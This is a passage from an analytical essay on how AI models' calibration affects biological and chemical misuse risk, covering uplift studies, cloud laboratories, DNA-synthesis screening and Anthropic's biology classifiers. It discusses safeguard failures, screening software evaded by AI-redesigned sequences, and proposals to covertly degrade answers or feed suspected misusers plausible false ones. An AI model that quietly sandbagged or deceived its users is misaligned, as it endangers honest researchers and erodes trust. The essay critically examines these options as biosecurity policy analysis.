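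Before the study began, the researchers defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise one. They found material uplift only for radiological plans. After they retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat of the tests showed no uplift above the threshold.

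In the chemical domain, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of cases, but the plans did not meet the standard for material uplift. A high rating for a model's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice helps people do better. This is another reason to be cautious about the chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1.

Adding more experts reduces random variation in the ratings but doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so nobody can check the experts' estimates of success against real outcomes. The experts could agree with each other and still all be too pessimistic about novices' plans or too easily impressed by fluent writing.

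There is some evidence that experts overestimate how much models help novices. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the participants without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. The first prediction is compatible with the result, given the small sample, but the second was about five times too high. This is only one set of forecasts about a single trial, but the question was the same kind that experts answer when they rate uplift.

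Evaluators could test their experts in a similar way. They could mix in plans for harmless projects whose results a laboratory already knows, ask for each plan's probability of success, and calculate the Brier components of the answers. They could then give more weight to experts whose probabilities separated the plans that worked from those that didn't. Skill at judging harmless plans might not carry over completely to weapons, but it would be better evidence of an expert's judgement than a job title.

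The outside reviewers propose that Anthropic let an independent assessor see all the non-public evidence behind its decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They point out that the organisation SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports. An assessor could check whether the experts' comments support Anthropic's account of them, but not whether the experts were right about the science.

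The experts who already red-team for Anthropic could also ask a model for its confidence in each factual claim, then mark the claim right or wrong, leaving out any that nobody can safely check. With 300 such claims, 60 of them wrong, a measured AUROC of about 0.75 would be accurate to within roughly 0.08 if the claims were independent. Claims from the same conversation tend to share mistakes, so the real margin would be wider. Even so, Anthropic could then put a number on "poor technical calibration" and compare it across models.

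## What happens if testing gets cheaper, or if a model's confidence is withheld?

Cheaper testing can make a model's confidence more or less useful to a misuser, depending on what a test cost before. If a test cost more than success was worth, a lower price can make the confidence signal useful. If tests were already cheap, a further fall in price makes the signal less useful but leaves the user at least as dangerous. Withholding the model's confidence would mainly hinder people who can run few tests, and would deprive honest researchers of warnings that an answer may be wrong. The option with the fewest drawbacks is probably to improve calibration for everyone while controlling who gets answers on hazardous topics.

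### Automated laboratories and computed confidence

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments that customers order through software. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the lowest previous cost by 40%. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram, counting only the components of the reaction.

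A user who can run 36,000 tests needs very little guidance from the model about which answers are right. Even if only one mixture in 1,000 were an improvement, the robots would find about 36 of them. Users can also repeat cheap tests to make up for their unreliability. In the earlier example, passing the imperfect test once raised the chance that an answer was right from 20% to 50%. Passing it a second time raises the chance to 80%, if the errors in the two tests are independent. Repeating the test helps the user as much as a good confidence signal does.

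The task suited robots unusually well because the protein glows, so an instrument could score every mixture. OpenAI tested only this one protein, and people still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures. The 40% fall was in the price of the protein, not in the price of checking a model's advice. The work shows that models can lower laboratory costs, but it doesn't measure how much they would lower a misuser's costs.

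Protein designers have also saved money by testing fewer designs. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Bennett and colleagues used structure-prediction programs to estimate how likely each design was to fold and bind as intended. Choosing designs this way raised the success rate almost tenfold, and such filtering has since become common.

The average cost of finding one working design is the price of a test divided by the hit rate. If a test costs $1 and 1% of designs work, the average cost is $100. Making the test 40% cheaper lowers that to $60, while raising the hit rate tenfold lowers it to $10. A language model's confidence adds less for someone who already has a good filter, unless it reflects something the filter misses.

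### What a 40% fall in cost would do

The effect of a cheaper test depends on how much the test cost to begin with. In the table, as before, success is worth 100, the model's only answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the signal is perfect. Each row shows what happens when the cost falls by 40%.

| Cost of a test | Value of the signal | Chance of success without the signal | Chance of success with the signal |
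|---|---|---|---|
| 120 → 72 | 0 → 5.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 20% |
| 60 → 36 | 8 → 12.8 | 0 → 0 | 20% → 20% |
| 25 → 15 | 15 → 12 | 0 → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| 5 → 3 | 4 → 2.4 | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |

The signal gains value in the top two rows, where the cost stays above the peak at 20, and loses value in the bottom two. In the top row, neither the cheaper test nor the signal alone would have made the user try, but together they do. In the third row, the signal loses value because the user is now dangerous without it. A fall in the value of calibration therefore doesn't mean that the overall hazard has fallen.

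Testing costs may also fall much faster for developers than for misusers. An AI company can legally hire a cloud laboratory, run thousands of harmless experiments, and use the results to train a model to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. A misuser without such a laboratory could then get a better-calibrated model without paying for any of the tests. This would be the worst combination for safety, because the model's confidence would become more reliable while the misuser's own tests remained expensive enough for that to matter. It is unknown whether calibration learned on harmless experiments would carry over to dangerous ones.

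### Keeping tests costly for misusers

Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous ones, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. A misuser who orders DNA for a test from such a company therefore risks being rejected or discovered, in addition to paying for the test.

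The United States made these checks compulsory for part of the market on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, researchers with federal funding must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. Both checks were previously voluntary. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until about October 2027.

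Biosecurity experts told *Science* that the policy was a real but limited improvement. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to enforce it, will get enough money for it.

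The policy also covers only federally funded researchers, and a lone misuser is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy's effect on that person depends on whether suppliers extend the same checks to all customers, as Esvelt hopes. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap and that the necessary text already exists.

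One candidate is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, which Tom Cotton introduced in the Senate in January 2026. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The bill describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader system. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, written before the November policy, also mentions a narrower House bill and a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for mandatory screening.

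National rules don't cover the rest of the world's suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of them. Britain has issued guidance, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep access to the American market.

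*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the two were independent, a supplier chosen at random would have about a 72% chance of both screening and doing it well. Monrad and colleagues also want public policies to leave misusers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Knowing this would help a misuser choose which attempts are worth making, just as a model's confidence would.

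Screening software also needs regular repair. In an October 2025 study described by the Hindustan Times, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared.

How well these checks work against a user with a calibrated model depends on what triggers them. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right and that every test carries the same risk of discovery, whatever the answer. At a risk of 10% per test, as calculated earlier, a user eventually succeeds 64% of the time without a confidence signal and 90% of the time with a perfect one. If better checks raise the risk to 50%, these figures fall to 17% and 50%. The checks greatly reduce the user's chance of success in both cases, but a perfect signal now triples that chance,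 compared with an increase of about two-fifths at the lower risk.

A calibrated model gives no such advantage against a check that responds only to the dangerous product, because the user still has to order or make the version that works. It also doesn't help a customer the supplier turns away at the start. Cloud laboratories could apply both kinds of check, since they can ask who the customer is and see each experiment before running it. They could then be cheap for honest customers while remaining risky for anyone trying to misuse them.

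### When better calibration removes a reason for a low risk rating

Anthropic gives poor calibration as one reason for placing Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so better calibration would weaken the case for that rating, even though it would benefit ordinary users. Anthropic's summary of the decision also mentions mistakes "that require significant expertise to catch". Better calibration would reduce this weakness too, because a team would need less expertise to catch mistakes that the model flagged.

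Anthropic also says it is "actively pursuing remedies to this limitation", but it is unclear which limitation it means. The sentence comes straight after the remark that the weaknesses may be more pronounced in the version used for red teaming, so the remedies may be for that version and not for the finished model's calibration. Either reading matters for the rating, because fixing the finished model's calibration would make it more capable, while fixing the test version might show that the model was already more capable than the red teamers thought.

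The rating would not necessarily change, because the model's other weaknesses would remain. If it did change, the effect might be smaller than the definition suggests. Anthropic introduced expanded restrictions on dual-use biology (research that could serve beneficial or harmful ends) for Mythos 5, and already applies them to Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic could find out in advance how much the rating depends on calibration. In a harmless exercise like the one on crop disease, a specialist could imitate a well-calibrated model by marking the model's doubtful answers without correcting them. If teams given the marked answers did as well as teams of specialists, poor calibration would be a large part of what keeps the model below the threshold. If they did worse, Anthropic could improve calibration with less concern about the rating.

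### Three ways to handle hazardous topics

A developer could improve calibration everywhere and restrict who gets answers on hazardous topics. It could also keep answering but withhold the model's confidence, or give plausible wrong answers to people it suspects of misuse. The table uses the earlier hit rates of 30% with a good signal and 5% without one. In the bottom row, the model replaces nine in ten of its right answers with wrong ones, and the user never notices.

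| What the misuser receives | Hit rate | Chance of success in six tests | Chance of success in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with informative confidence | 30% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| The same answers without confidence | 5% | 26% | 99.4% |
| Mostly wrong answers in place of right ones | 0.5% | 3% | 39% |

Withholding the model's confidence makes a large difference to the user with six tests and almost none to the user with 100. Wrong answers hinder both, but the bottom row exaggerates their effect on the second user, who would probably turn to another source after dozens of failures. The effect of blocking the answers altogether doesn't depend on the cost of a test, because the user receives nothing to test.

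### Controlling access: the safeguards on Claude Fable

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to control access by blocking almost all biology questions. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect restricted requests and send them to a less capable model, and the user can see when this happens. The company accepted many false alarms because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

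A narrower boundary around dangerous biology is hard to draw. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can present their work as similar research.

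Anthropic reported in August that, after it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, biology questions triggered the fallback about 85% less often in its tests. Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use it for most of their research. Fable 5.1 kept the same level of protection, and Fable 5.2 later cut blocks by 40%. If Fable 5.1 blocked as often as the updated Fable 5, about nine of every 100 original blocks would remain in Fable 5.2.

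Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted users models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is working with the US government on access to its Mythos models and has enrolled the first participants. Verification lets a researcher benefit from both the model's knowledge and its confidence. It also adds a customer check like those at DNA suppliers, but at an earlier stage of the work.

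A weakness of this approach is that blocked users still get an answer from Opus 5, a weaker model, so on restricted topics its calibration matters more than Fable's. If Anthropic improved calibration across all its models, some of the benefit would reach the people it had blocked, so it would need to assess the fallback model's confidence as well as its knowledge.

Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats by its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This is not evidence that any contractor misused a model. Developers of open models have even less control, because anyone can run these models on their own computer.

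### Withholding the model's confidence

A developer could instead let the model answer questions on hazardous topics but train it not to say how sure it is. One advantage is that an honest researcher with a legal laboratory can usually run more tests than a misuser who has to avoid attention, and so depends less on the model's stated confidence. At the hit rates in the table, withholding that confidence would lower the chance of success by 62 percentage points for a misuser with six tests. For a researcher with 30 tests, it would lower the chance by 21 points, from near certainty to 79%.

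That researcher would also need an average of 20 tests for each success, rather than about three with the signal. Honest researchers far outnumber misusers, and many of them, including students and scientists in poorly funded laboratories, have small test budgets too.

If a model's stated confidence is withheld, users can still ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. One of the earlier comparisons found that this agreement can have more resolution than the stated confidence. Fully withholding the signal would therefore also mean hiding how much the answers vary, which is much harder than deleting a percentage. In practice, withholding confidence might hinder only less experienced users, though they are also the people who most need help recognising errors.

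Withholding a model's confidence can also mislead users. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, so an answer without a hedge may seem more certain than it is. Some misusers might then make an attempt that an honest "probably wrong" would have deterred. The missing hedge would make no difference to those who already assume the model is unreliable.

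Withholding a model's confidence could also cause accidents. A warning that the model is unsure whether a substance is safe to handle expresses its confidence, and such warnings matter most on the topics where the developer would withhold it. The developer could exempt safety advice, but the model's doubts about safety often concern the same facts that determine whether a procedure works.

Withholding a model's confidence could therefore be useful only for requests that are neither clearly dangerous nor clearly harmless. If a request is clearly dangerous, it makes more sense to block the answer than to provide it without a confidence score, and if it is clearly harmless, there is no reason to withhold anything. For requests in between, Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model is already an alternative that the user can see.

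### Giving plausible wrong answers

Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, participated in the in silico trial with novices. In its post about the results, it repeats the study's untested suggestion of misleading suspected misusers, here by giving them "plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk queries".

How soon a misuser would detect deliberately misleading answers depends on how long each test takes. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is deliberately misleading them, and that an honest model would be right 60% of the time and a misleading one never. After one failed test, the user should put the chance of deception at 71%, and after three at 94%. Three tests would take three minutes if each takes a minute, as it may with an exploit on copied software, but half a year if each takes two months.

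False answers would thus be nearly useless in much cyber work and most effective in slow laboratory work. Within biology and chemistry, they would work better for novel methods than for known ones, which a user can check against published sources. But the teams most likely to attempt something novel may include specialists who would recognise the error.

Anthropic has already faced objections to a milder form of concealment. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 system card on how the model would become less effective on requests to help develop advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity were visible from the start.

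Researchers objected strongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the writer Dean Ball, who called the failure to tell users "shockingly hostile". Within days, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised. Willison reproduces its explanation, which includes a serious argument for hidden safeguards: people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic still called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Giving deliberately false answers would go further than the company's plan, which was only to make its model less helpful.

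False alarms are a greater problem when the user can't see them. Suppose one biology user in 100,000 is a misuser, and a classifier flags 99% of misusers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 honest users for each misuser. Those 1,000 people would know they were getting a weaker answer if the fallback were visible, but if the developer gave them false answers instead, they might build months of work on an error that the developer introduced.

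Honest users who got a false answer instead of a refusal would also see no reason to complain. Fable 5's blocking was so broad that one observer joked that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Users could report these mistaken refusals because they saw them. If the model had answered falsely instead, neither they nor Anthropic could easily have found out how often it was happening.

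A developer might try to deter misusers without lying, by announcing only that some answers on dangerous topics could be false. If a test costs 15 and success is worth 100, a misuser who believes an answer has a 20% chance of being right will test it. A misuser who suspects that half the right answers have been replaced will put the chance at 10% and give up. But the announcement would give honest researchers the same reason to doubt the model, including when it warned them about a real danger.

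The strongest objection to giving false answers is the risk of accidents. False answers would delay misusers longest in the fields where acting on them is most likely to hurt someone. A wrong answer about software usually produces a program that doesn't work, but one about a toxic substance or a pathogen can injure whoever tries it, including an honest student whom the classifier flagged by mistake, as well as colleagues and neighbours.
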